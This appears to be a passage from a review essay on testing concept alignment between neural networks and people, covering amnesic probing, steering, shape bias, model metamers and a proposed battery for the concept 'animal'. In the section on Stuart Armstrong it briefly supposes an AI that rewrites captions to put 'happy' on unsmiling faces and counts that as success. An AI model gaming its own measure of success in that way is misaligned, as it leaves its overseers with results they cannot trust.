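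| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, yet removing that information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removing them (about 0.09), although six cases are too few to say much about properties in general.

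BERT did make some use of phrase boundaries. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Amnesic probing shows only whether the layers after the intervention need the removed information.

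The larger effects in the table are less certain, because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of the embedding, whatever those directions represent. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the tests with two more precise methods. Mean projection finds a direction for each class by taking the class's average embedding and subtracting the average embedding of all other classes. LEACE provably removes everything that a linear probe could use to detect the property. Each method removes only 12 to 45 directions. The table gives word accuracy after removing the property, with the result for random directions in brackets.

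| Method | Grammatical role | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, repeated | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Class averages | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three tests, but with the newer methods, removing the property always did more. BERT does use grammar to predict words, but removing grammatical information with LEACE lowers its accuracy by only 7, 23 and 4 percentage points, compared with 87, 82 and 32 in the original study. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't repeat the tests on phrase boundaries. Those original results are probably more reliable, because removing too much information makes a property look more important than it is, and phrase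 boundaries looked unimportant.

### Does a concept have a direction?

Amnesic probing assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a concept corresponds to one or more directions in the embedding. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report that 447 papers used the term in 2025, not always in the same sense. The strong version of the hypothesis is that all the features a network uses are represented as directions, and the weak version is that some are.

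The strong version is false. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one kind of network marks a word's position in a sequence by distance from a centre. If small distances stand for one group and large distances for another, no flat boundary can separate the two, so a linear probe finds nothing to remove, although a later layer could still tell the groups apart. Many examples support the weak version, but Lee and colleagues point out that it is nearly impossible to refute, since a failure with one feature or model doesn't rule it out for others. They argue that a claim about linear representation needs to specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

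A causal version from the group that studied categories in Gemma links three claims about word pairs that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen": the differences lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. The supporting theory covers only a model's last layer.

How accurately a probe separates things in an embedding can depend heavily on which feature is tested. Researchers trained a language model on records of Othello, a board game with black and white pieces, and then trained linear probes to recover the board from the model's embeddings. The probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead classified pieces by whether they belonged to the player about to move.

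Given whose turn it is, labelling pieces as black or white carries the same information as labelling them as the mover's or the opponent's. Let s be 1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one, and let p be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Then s × p is 1 for the mover's own pieces and −1 for the opponent's. If the embedding has axes for p and s × p, a flat boundary can't separate black from white, for the same reason that one couldn't separate grue emeralds from the rest. A poor probe score can therefore mean that the network contains the information but groups the pieces differently from the researcher.

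### Changing a property

Removing a property shows whether the network needs it. To see whether it is enough to produce a behaviour, researchers put it in. In activation patching, they copy part of a network's internal activity from one input to another and check whether the output follows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts the two methods in this way. Researchers can also steer a model by adding a multiple of a direction v to the embedding:

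h′ = h + αv

One team found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model. Strengthening the feature made the model write about the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes, but it doesn't show that the feature has no other effects.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether concepts that are separate in a model's representation can also be changed separately. They generated about 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar, and labelled each for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They studied two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, mostly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts an embedding into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then rebuilds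 the embedding from those features.

The features looked well separated. Most were informative about only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from them almost perfectly. The main flaw was that each concept was spread over several features, and the best result usually required about ten.

The researchers then took the feature that correlated best with each concept, set it to five times its highest normal value and rebuilt the embedding. Probes on the model's last layer measured how this changed the log-odds of every concept. Selectivity compares the intended effect with the side effects:

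selectivity = |change in the target concept| / sum of |changes in the other concepts|

If steering towards science writing changes the log-odds of science writing by 2 and those of tense, voice and sentiment by a total of 4, the selectivity is 0.5. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and autoencoder. The best single feature reached 1.29.

These scores look worse than they are because the denominator adds up many side effects. Voice and tense have two values each and sentiment has three, so steering toward science writing can disturb seven values. With a selectivity of 0.45, each side effect would average about a third of the intended effect, which is still far from independent control. Setting a feature to five times its maximum also takes the model well outside its normal range, which may cause some of the side effects.

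When Mueller and colleagues next steered two features at once, the combined effect almost exactly equalled the sum of the separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1.00). The features therefore didn't interfere with each other, but each still changed several concepts. Likewise, separate regions for animals and furniture don't show that a network's representation of one property, such as being alive, can be changed without also changing its representation of another, such as being outdoors.

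### Recognising a concept and producing an answer

A model may also represent a concept through features that have little effect on its next-word prediction. For example, if a report quotes an insult and the natural next word is "removed", the model can recognise the insult without repeating it. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which features raised a toxicity probe's score and which raised the probability of the next word, then removed each set.

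In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that mattered only to the probe cut the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing those that mattered only to the next word changed that word every time but lowered the toxicity score only to 101.8. For truthfulness, removing the probe-only features changed the next word in 25% of cases. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing them hardly affected the truthfulness score.

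Palit and colleagues conclude that the model's internal recognition of a concept and its output are separable. But they had chosen each set of features for its lack of influence on the other target, so a clear split was likely. Removing the features that influenced both targets cut the toxicity score by 66 points and changed the next word 38% of the time. The experiment also looked only one word ahead, so it can't rule out that recognising an insult affects later words. It shows only that a probe's score can change a great deal without an immediate effect on behaviour.

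Another way to relate concepts to behaviour is to test whether the model's training loss is sensitive to them. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, did this at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models. At each point they used probes to find the directions for 12 properties, such as parts of speech and types of name. They also calculated the gradient of the loss, which measures how a small change in the embedding would affect the model's next-word prediction error.

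If a property's directions span k of the embedding's d dimensions, and π is the share of the squared gradient that lies within them, the researchers calculate

engagement = log₂[π / (k/d)]

A random set of directions would have an engagement of about 0. The final measure, Concept Energy, subtracts the engagement for a control task with random labels. For example, if 10 of 1,000 dimensions hold 8% of the squared gradient, that is 8 times their 1% share, so the engagement is log₂ 8 = 3. If the control directions hold 2%, their engagement is 1 and the Concept Energy is 2.

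Concept Energy reached its first clear peak before the steepest rise in probe accuracy for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. This order depends partly on using the first peak to time Concept Energy. When the researchers instead used the point when half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated, Concept Energy came first for only 4 of the 12 properties in each model.

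The study also shows that a property can remain readable from the embeddings while the model's behaviour moves away from it. Early in training, the models' predictions moved towards the overall frequencies of words, and they were closest at step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger. The predictions then moved away, but probes could still read word frequency from the embeddings. Concept Energy measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes along certain directions. Wang and colleagues warn that it is not evidence that a model uses a concept. The directions may represent something that merely accompanies the concept.

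### Behaviour can depend on the wrong concept

The same limit applies to interventions. If a classifier takes a reasoning shortcut and recognises wolves by the snow behind them, removing the direction that separates wolves from dogs would ruin its answers, and adding that direction to a dog's embedding would change the answer to "wolf". Both interventions would show that the classifier uses the direction, even though it represents snow.

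Palit and colleagues found signs that their probes relied on features that track something other than the intended concept. One of the main features for detecting false statements responded strongly to place names, because many false statements in the data had the form "The capital of France is Berlin". The most informative feature for sentiment was almost equally active for positive and negative reviews, so it probably detected that the text was a review.

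*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) finds that CLIP separates paintings by people from paintings by AI without being trained to do so. The paper suggests that CLIP may rely on different statistical evidence from human vision. If so, the separation reflects differences that people don't perceive.

### Two concepts that fit the same training data

In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes an AI system that learns from pictures of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, and every other face has the word "sad". The system could learn to recognise the expression or to read the caption, and either would give the right answer every time. If the system is later able to change the captions, it could put "happy" on faces that aren't smiling and count that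 as success.

Let f be 1 for a smile and −1 otherwise, and let c be 1 for the caption "happy" and −1 for "sad". Suppose the system calls a face happy when

af + bc > 0

In training, f and c are always equal, so the score is (a + b)f, and any weights with a positive sum classify every training picture correctly. For a smiling face captioned "sad", the score is a − b. If a = 2 and b = 1, the system goes by the smile, but if a = 1 and b = 2, it goes by the caption. The training pictures all lie at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and we can't tell from these two separate groups which weights the system has learned.

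Armstrong proposes that when such features stop occurring together, the system should generate several possible interpretations of its training, based on what else it has seen. In another of his examples, each picture shows the same digit twice, one above the other, and the label is that digit. People see two possible rules: read the top digit or read the bottom one. But a rule based on any single stroke of either digit would work just as well. Unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one would suggest that the top and bottom can differ, while pictures that mix left and right halves would suggest dividing the image into left and right instead.

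People do not always extend a concept in just one way. Armstrong mentions that the old idea of temperature developed into two concepts, the physical quantity and how hot something feels. A model that extended "temperature" to either one would be extending it in a way that people also have.

### Shape against texture

The best-known test with conflicting cues combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the skin of an elephant. Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in 2018, with 1,280 images in 16 categories. If a model gives the shape's category for nₛ images and the texture's for nₜ, then

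shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

Adults have a shape bias of about 0.96, and most networks score between 0.2 and 0.4 (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*). The shape and texture in a photograph normally belong to the same animal, so a network can classify the photograph correctly from either one. AligNet's better accuracy on difficult photographs is therefore not evidence that its models use shape as people do.

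Training can reduce a network's preference for texture. Newborns see blurred images with little contrast and weak colour, and their vision improves over years. Lu and colleagues trained networks in a similar way, starting with degraded images and gradually making them clearer. On 1.5 million photographs, this raised a standard network's shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90. A milder version reached 0.70 and also raised accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%. In separate tests of one version, contrast mattered most. Changing contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone and 0.85 for all three changes together.

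Lu and colleagues also tested models on pictures of scenes whose parts form a larger hidden shape. The standard network named the shape 8.7% of the time, GPT-4o 15.2%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 21.2%, and their most shape-biased network 36.2%. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the scores of those two don't show how well current systems do.

In plots of the embeddings, only the networks trained on the gradually clearer images grouped these pictures by hidden shape. The others mostly grouped them by scene, including a network that was trained on images with altered textures and had one of the higher scores for shape bias. Such plots can distort distances, but the result fits the networks' answers. A network that relies more on shape than texture in one test may still group images by scene in another.

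Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that the original test is unreliable. They asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in a picture and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On the original images, kappa was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. People's strong preference for shape may therefore be partly because they couldn't recognise some of the textures.

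The ratio also doesn't show how well a model recognises either cue. A model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias, 0.8, as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The usual scoring allows only the test's own categories as answers. Under that scoring, convolutional networks (an older type of image network) identified 20% of shapes and 30% of textures on average. When they could choose any ImageNet label, the figures fell to 4% and 21%. These averages give shape biases of 0.40 and 0.16, so the scoring alone can more than double the measured shape bias.

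Kim and colleagues replaced the older test with one that uses 6,000 clearer images, half for recognising shapes and half for textures. It scores each cue separately, based on how high the model ranks the correct label. Human agreement rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, and the convolutional networks identified 46% of shapes and 63% of textures. The networks still do better with textures, but the older test greatly exaggerated how badly they recognise shapes.

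More recent studies look at the influence of language. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to the training of image networks makes them rely markedly less on texture and more on shape. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested six models that process both images and language, including Idefics3-8B and Phi-4-multimodal, on objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. The models reported the colour in the picture 64% to 79% of the time. Naming an object that has a typical colour lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.04 to 0.09. The image therefore mattered more than the word, but what the models had learned about objects' typical colours still affected their answers.

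### Images that only the model recognises

Unlike cue-conflict images, which test a difference researchers already suspect, model metamers can reveal differences nobody has thought of. In human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same internal activity in a model as a natural photograph does.

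Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them by starting with random noise. If F(x) is the activity that an image x produces at a chosen layer, they repeatedly adjusted a noise image x′ to reduce

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ / ‖F(x)‖

while leaving the model unchanged. They kept the result only if the match was far closer than for random pairs of photographs and the model gave both images the same label. People then had to choose which of 16 categories each image belonged to, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

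Metamers from early layers usually looked like the original photographs. For the last layers of all ten standard image models tested, people's accuracy was close to chance, and many of the images looked like noise. Models trained without labels and speech models trained to recognise words gave similar results.

A model has to map many different images to nearly the same point, because a typical input image contains about 150,000 numbers and its embedding may contain 768. Recognising a dog also requires ignoring some differences, such as lighting. Metamers are therefore not in themselves a failure, but the models fail by also ignoring differences that, for people, turn a dog into noise.

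This limits what one can conclude from separated groups. If a dog's metamer has nearly the same embedding as the dog, it falls among the animals, and no measure of separation on natural photographs would reveal this. The animal region includes images that no person would call an animal, along with the animals in the test set.

Feather and colleagues found that training models on images with altered textures, which makes the models rely more on shape, did not make their metamers easier to recognise. Adversarial training helped considerably. It searches for small changes to an image that would make the model mislabel it, and trains the model to resist them. Even with this training, people recognised metamers from the last layers less well than photographs.

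Whether other models recognised a model's metamers best predicted whether people would, so much of the mismatch with human perception is peculiar to each model. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this, confirming that metamers from the late layers of single networks are unrecognisable but finding that images matched to several networks at once can look natural. What the networks share seems closer to human vision than what any one of them has learned.

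One fair reason not to treat a metamer as an ordinary classification error is that people judge real objects and will never meet these images. This reason is weaker if a system searches for images that satisfy a model's concept, because the search can go beyond natural photographs, as the captions do in Armstrong's example.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a related effect with images altered so that the original model still classifies all of them correctly. At the strongest alteration, CLIP's accuracy fell to 24% on small images and 33% on ImageNet photographs, where guessing would give 10%. With random noise of equal strength, CLIP still classified 61% of the ImageNet photographs correctly. These figures use CLIP as a substitute for human viewers, so they are weaker evidence about people than the recognition experiments by Feather and colleagues.

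### Extending a new property

People also extend concepts by category-based induction. For example, someone who learns that poodles have an unfamiliar organ may expect golden retrievers to have it too. People usually generalize more readily from a typical member of a category, such as a robin among birds, than from an unusual one, such as a penguin.

Suppose a model extends a property from one bird to another with strength e^(−d), where d is the distance between them. If the robin is at 1 on a line, the gull at 2 and the penguin at 5, the strength is 0.37 from robin to gull and 0.05 from penguin to gull. Swapping the robin and penguin also swaps these strengths. The separation of birds from fish is unchanged, but the model now extends the property more strongly from penguin to gull than from robin to gull.

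Language models' word embeddings correlate only weakly with people's typicality ratings, which is a reason to expect such differences if a model extends properties by distance. This isn't direct evidence, because a language model can also use facts it has learned about robins and penguins. AligNet's student models became better at recognising subclasses that a probe had not seen, which is a step towards this kind of inference. But the probe extends a label it has learned from many examples, whereas a person can learn one new fact about one bird and judge which other animals it applies to.

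## What would be a better test of concept alignment?

Researchers use "concept alignment" for several kinds of agreement, and a good score on one is little evidence of the others. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of how these kinds differ. The framework compares two neural networks, so it must be adapted to compare a network with a person.

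### Four ways for two networks to match

Suppose two networks process the same picture and produce the embeddings x₁ and x₂. In this framework, each network has its own sparse autoencoder, with an encoder E that produces the list of features (the code) and a decoder D that rebuilds the embedding. Translation requires that

D₂(E₁(x₁)) = x₂

so the second decoder can rebuild its own network's embedding from the other network's code. Concept consistency requires that

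E₁(x₁) = E₂(x₂)

so feature 7, for example, stands for the same thing in both networks.

Both formulas apply to single pictures. Each also has a weaker version for distributions, which requires only that the translated embeddings, or the codes, have the same overall spread as the other network's. The framework therefore has four properties, one for each combination of representations or concepts with single instances or distributions. Two networks can satisfy the weaker versions and still disagree completely. If half the pictures show animals and half show furniture, a translation that swapped the two groups could still reproduce the overall spread.

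Translation and concept consistency imply each other under two conditions. If each autoencoder rebuilds its own embeddings perfectly, D₂(E₂(x₂)) = x₂, so matching codes guarantee a correct translation. A correct translation guarantees matching codes only if no two codes rebuild the same embedding. Sparse autoencoders usually break this second condition because they have far more features than the embedding has dimensions (eight times as many in this study). Suppose features 7 and 12 each rebuild the second network's embedding of a fox on their own. If one network marks foxes with feature 7 and the other with feature 12, translation works perfectly but the concepts don't match.

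### What InterVenchA measures

Dhimoila and colleagues built a benchmark, InterVenchA, that scores translation and concept consistency separately. It tests whether something learned from one network's features also works in another network. For example, the researchers train a probe to recognise ImageNet classes from a few of the first network's features, then apply the same weights to the same-numbered features in the second. If the probe still works, the features correspond. Other tests remove the features that matter for one task and check whether removing the same features from the second network has the same effect. The translation score uses these tests on the embeddings instead of the codes, and also includes how accurately one network's code rebuilds the other's embedding.

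They trained autoencoders on ImageNet photographs for three vision models (a ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP) and varied which properties the training rewarded.

| Training rewarded | Translation score | Concept consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding only | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Concept consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Both, for distributions only | 0.143 | 0.000 |
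| Both, with 1 picture in 100 paired | 0.732 | 0.795 |
| Both, with 1 picture in 1,000 paired | 0.602 | 0.544 |

Training for one property didn't produce the other. The 0.140 in the third row isn't evidence of translation, since autoencoders with no alignment training score almost the same. Matching distributions alone also failed. But when the researchers also revealed which embeddings came from the same picture for 1% of the data, which is still about 12,000 ImageNet pictures, the scores equalled or exceeded those from fully paired training. The pairs seem to matter most, since Dhimoila and colleagues note that they give high scores even without the distributional terms.

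To check the benchmark against human perception, they asked eight colleagues and relatives to complete 2,063 trials. In each trial, participants saw the photographs that most strongly activated one feature of one network. They then chose which of two other sets was more similar, the set from the corresponding feature in another network or the set from a random feature. Participants chose the corresponding set 66.5% of the time when the benchmark rated the feature well aligned, 58.6% when it rated the feature badly aligned, and 51.7% when the autoencoders had no alignment training.

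After adjusting for differences between participants and between features, the odds of a correct choice were 1.50 times as high for well-aligned features as for badly aligned ones, and 2.75 times as high as for the unaligned autoencoders. Odds are p/(1 − p), so these ratios look larger than the differences in percentages. The benchmark tracks what people see, but people still missed a third of the matches for well-aligned features. The researchers picked features from the extremes, with transfer accuracy above 90% or below 20%, which should have made the difference easier to detect.

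A high InterVenchA score can also come from a shared shortcut. If feature 7 responds to grass in both networks, the networks are consistent, though neither has the concept of an animal. The benchmark originally included a test for this, using photographs of water birds and land birds in which the background usually indicated the type of bird. Dhimoila and colleagues dropped it from the vision scores because their three models hardly relied on the backgrounds, which made the results too noisy to use.

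### When one of the systems is a person

The formulas need an embedding and an encoder for each system, and researchers can't observe either in a person. They can record people's choices, ratings, words, response times and some of their brain activity. An embedding fitted to people's choices could take the place of x₂, but it would only summarise their behaviour on one task. Researchers also can't remove a feature from someone's concept of an animal to see what changes. They can change only what the person sees or is asked.

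The difference between translation and concept consistency still matters. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) describes an experiment on how closely a listener's brain activity matches a speaker's. Language models' ratings of meaning explained this match about as well as human ratings did, but through different dimensions of meaning. The models could predict the brain data without organising meaning as people do, much as one network's code can rebuild another's embedding without using the same features.

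We can't observe a person's concepts directly, so the best evidence is what the person can do with them. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) lists thirteen operations that recur in research on animals, people and AI, and illustrates each with the concept of a zebra.

| Operation | Example |
|---|---|
| Abstraction | Extracting the stripes that zebras share and ignoring where each one lives |
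| Analogy | Seeing that a horse is to a zebra as a dog is to a wolf |
| Categorisation | Recognising a new animal at the zoo as a zebra |
| Communication | Using the word "zebra" so that a listener thinks of the same thing |
| Composition | Combining "horse" and "stripes" |
| Contextualisation | Understanding "zebra" differently in "zebra crossing" |
| Discrimination | Telling a zebra from a horse |
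| Generalisation | Applying "zebra" to an unfamiliar subspecies |
| Grounding | Connecting the concept to how zebras feel and smell |
| Inference | Concluding that an animal eats plants because it is a zebra |
| Learning | Acquiring the concept from picture books or visits to the zoo |
| Revision | Changing its boundary on learning that an okapi is not a zebra |
| Similarity | Judging a zebra to be closer to a horse than to a giraffe |

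Shani doesn't claim the list is complete. It is still a useful check on any test of alignment, because separation in an embedding is directly relevant to only a few of the operations on it, mainly categorisation and discrimination.

Shani also compared nine categorisation methods with human categories, and one item shows why several tests can agree and still be wrong. Four methods that used the same word embeddings all placed "crowbar" among the birds. Its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.735 with that of "crow" and no more than 0.32 with that of any other tool, apparently because the model splits the word into pieces. Shani points out that the four methods share one input, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence.

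### Testing a concept through conversation

People often discover that they mean different things by a word only when they try to do something together. In an example from *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025), someone asks a designer to make a poster more appealing for a five-year-old. The designer adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted less text and bolder shapes.

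Subramonyam and colleagues describe each person's interpretation as a frame, which lists the attributes that matter for the task (such as colour and amount of text), their preferred values, how they depend on each other, what is not allowed, and which goals come first. Two people are misaligned if their frames differ in ways that affect the task. An alignment game starts when something reveals such a difference. One partner offers an example, a counterexample, a hypothetical case or some other move, and the other accepts it, rejects it or proposes something else. They continue until the remaining differences no longer matter for the task. Subramonyam and colleagues call this task-sufficient alignment.

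Their paper offers a framework for designing interfaces and includes no user study, but researchers could turn it into a test. Suppose someone checking a flat for allergens asks a model to find the animals in photographs of it, and the model returns a cat and a teddy bear. The person replies that the teddy bear doesn't count because it isn't alive. Researchers would then check whether the model leaves out a china dog in the next photograph but includes a hamster. They would also give people the same correction and compare their choices with the model's, to see whether it extends the correction as they do.

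A conversation can test communication, contextualisation and revision, which distances in an embedding don't measure. But it tests only behaviour, and a model's description of how it understands "animal" may not match the process that produces its answers. Subramonyam and colleagues avoid treating the frame as a readout of the model's internal state.

### A test battery for "animal"

The six tests below combine methods from separate lines of research. The combination is not a published standard, and nobody has validated it as a whole. The tests are designed for a model that can answer questions about pictures and that places animals far from other things in its embedding.

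| Test | What it measures | Result that counts against alignment | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null baseline | Separation of animals from everything else, compared with random groupings of the same categories | Random groupings separate about as well | Chance, many dimensions, or classes that are all equally far apart |
| Held-out categories | Probe accuracy on kinds of animal and non-animal that the probe has not seen | Accuracy close to guessing | Memorised categories |
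| Graded judgements | Agreement with people's odd-one-out choices and typicality ratings | Agreement far below that between people | A correct boundary with the wrong distances around it |
| Cue conflict | Answers when appearance, texture or setting points to the wrong category | Answers follow the misleading cue where people's don't | A shortcut such as grass or fur |
| Removal | Effect of removing the animal direction on animal tasks and on other tasks | No effect, or equal damage to everything | Information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use |
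| New property | Which things the model extends an unfamiliar fact to | The fact spreads without regard to kind | A category that supports naming but not inference |

**Null baseline.** A probe could separate almost any grouping of 40 categories in hundreds of dimensions, so the separation ratio is a more informative measure. Researchers could compute it for the 20 animal categories against the 20 others, then for many random groupings of the same size. If r of m random groupings score at least as high as the real one, then

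p = (1 + r) / (1 + m)

With 999 random groupings, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. A fully collapsed network would fail this test because its classes are all equally distant, so every grouping has the same ratio. Groupings matched for background and colour would make the test stricter.

The choice of non-animals matters as much as the choice of animals. A probe trained to separate mammals and birds from furniture and vehicles could succeed by detecting whether something is natural. It would then classify an oak tree as an animal, partly because the training examples never distinguished being an animal from being natural. The training set should therefore include some natural things that aren't animals, such as trees, and the test set should include others, such as rocks and lakes. Fish and insects could serve as the held-out animals.

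**Graded judgements.** A better test should score triplets of three animals separately from triplets that cross categories, as in Levels. It could also use typicality ratings to check, for example, whether people and the model both treat a dog as a better example of an animal than a jellyfish is.

The order of comparison can also matter. Born and colleagues note that the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected the idea of similarity as distance in 1977, partly because people's judgements are asymmetric. For instance, people might say that a zebra is more like a horse than a horse is like a zebra. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, so no fixed embedding can match both answers. Researchers should therefore ask in both orders and use the average of the two answers to set the noise ceiling for distances.

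**Cue conflict.** Objects that look like animals, such as a cuddly toy or a butterfly-shaped rattle, are a good test of whether a network shares the human concept "animal". *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (Duyck, Costantino and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier recordings in which high-level visual cortex grouped such lookalikes with animals. It tests networks on 99 pictures, a third each of animals, lookalikes and ordinary objects. It correlates each network's table of distances between the pictures with two idealised tables, one that groups lookalikes with animals and one that groups them with objects.

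| Training of the network (AlexNet) | Lookalikes with animals | Lookalikes with objects |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Further training on animate and inanimate things, without lookalikes | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Further training with lookalikes labelled as animals | 0.57 | 0.16 |

Teaching the network to separate animals from objects therefore didn't make it treat lookalikes as the visual cortex does. Nor did training it on faces and bodies, making it rely more on shape, adding recurrent connections, or using a model informed by language. AlexNet is an old network, but Duyck and colleagues found similar results for their main comparison using another, VGG.

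It is less clear which answer a model should give for lookalikes. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp as people viewed them. The earliest responses resembled those to animals, while signals that reflected what the things really were came later and were weaker. An adult who briefly sees a cuddly toy as a bear also knows that it isn't alive. The battery should therefore test both what a model treats a thing as looking like and what it treats the thing as being. A model that always groups toys with furniture, or always with animals, reproduces only part of the human response.

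*Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images* (Boger and Firestone, 2026) provides a way to control for shape and texture. The study used an image generator to make pictures that look like one thing upright and another when rotated, such as a dog and a boot, so both views contain the same pixels. People found a target 75 to 124 milliseconds faster when it looked like an animal and the surrounding pictures didn't, or vice versa. Neither silhouettes of the same pictures nor written labels produced this effect, so neither orientation nor the words alone can explain it.

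A model that relies mainly on texture should place both views of such a picture close together, while one that recognises animals should place the dog with other animals and the boot with other objects. But in all six pairs of pictures the alternative to the animal is man-made, so the test can't separate "animal" from "natural". The pictures also come from a neural network, so other networks may recognise them more easily than ordinary drawings of the same quality.

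**Removal.** Researchers would use LEACE to remove the direction that separates animals from other things, then check whether only the tasks that depend on the concept suffer. InterVenchA has a score for this kind of selectivity, which needs only small changes here. If accuracy on a task is a before removal, a′ afterwards and a₀ when the whole embedding is blank, then

share kept = (a′ − a₀) / (a − a₀)

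The score is the share of accuracy lost on animal tasks multiplied by the share kept on other tasks, counting only accuracy above what a blank embedding gives. Suppose accuracy at deciding whether something is an animal falls from 90% to 58%, and a blank embedding gives 50%. The model has kept 8 of its 40 points above the blank embedding, so the share lost is 0.8. If accuracy at naming the setting falls only from 70% to 64%, and a blank embedding gives 10%, the model has kept 54 of 60 points, or 0.9. The score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Removing nothing scores 0, and so does destroying the whole embedding. Removing the same number of random directions gives the baseline.

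This test needs a model that uses its embedding to perform a task. Researchers would have to attach a classifier to AligNet's student models, and the result would partly depend on that classifier.

**New property.** The last test gives the model an invented fact, such as that zebras have an organ called a blick, and asks what else has one. People would probably expect it in horses more than in sparrows, and not at all in trees. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) found that language models also acquire this graded pattern during training, and that they represent two things more similarly when the category they share is more specific. Larger models did worse at this when the amount of training data stayed the same. When the prompt implied a different taxonomy from the one the model had learned, the model followed the prompt, so the wording of the question should not suggest how the things are related.

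The form of the fact should also affect the model's answer. Researchers can use the human pattern described in *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) as a target. People extend a property to a new bear most readily if they hear that all bears have it, less readily if they hear that "bears" have it, and least readily if they hear that some bears do. A model that gave the same answer for all three statements would be relying on similarity and ignoring what it had been told about the bears.

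Lookalikes are also useful here. A person may see a toy zebra as an animal at first glance, but won't expect it to have a blick. A model that attributes a blick to the toy but not to a horse has learned what zebras look like but not what kind of thing they are.

The results are more informative reported separately than averaged. If a model passes the first three tests but fails removal, its embedding is arranged much as people's judgements would suggest, but the tested layers don't use the direction that marks animals. If it passes removal but fails cue conflict, the layers use that direction, but it may represent fur rather than animals. The first three tests also use the same embedding, so, as with the crowbar, a flaw in it could affect all three.

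### Limits of the battery

Any test stops being good evidence once developers train on it. Duyck and colleagues produced the human-like response to lookalikes just by including lookalikes in the training data. That made the network useful for studying how people might acquire the response, but the same score would mean much less in a model whose developers wanted it to pass. In a more extreme case, *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) adjusted artificial data directly until they closely resembled recordings from monkeys' brains. Some of the data reached similarity scores near 1 but encoded the variables of the monkeys' task, such as the direction of moving dots, less well than the recordings did.

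Developers could keep some test items secret and replace them regularly, but a model can still learn the general form of a test. A better safeguard is to give more weight to kinds of test the model was not trained for. For AligNet's student models, tests of cue conflict, removal and new properties would count for more than graded judgements.

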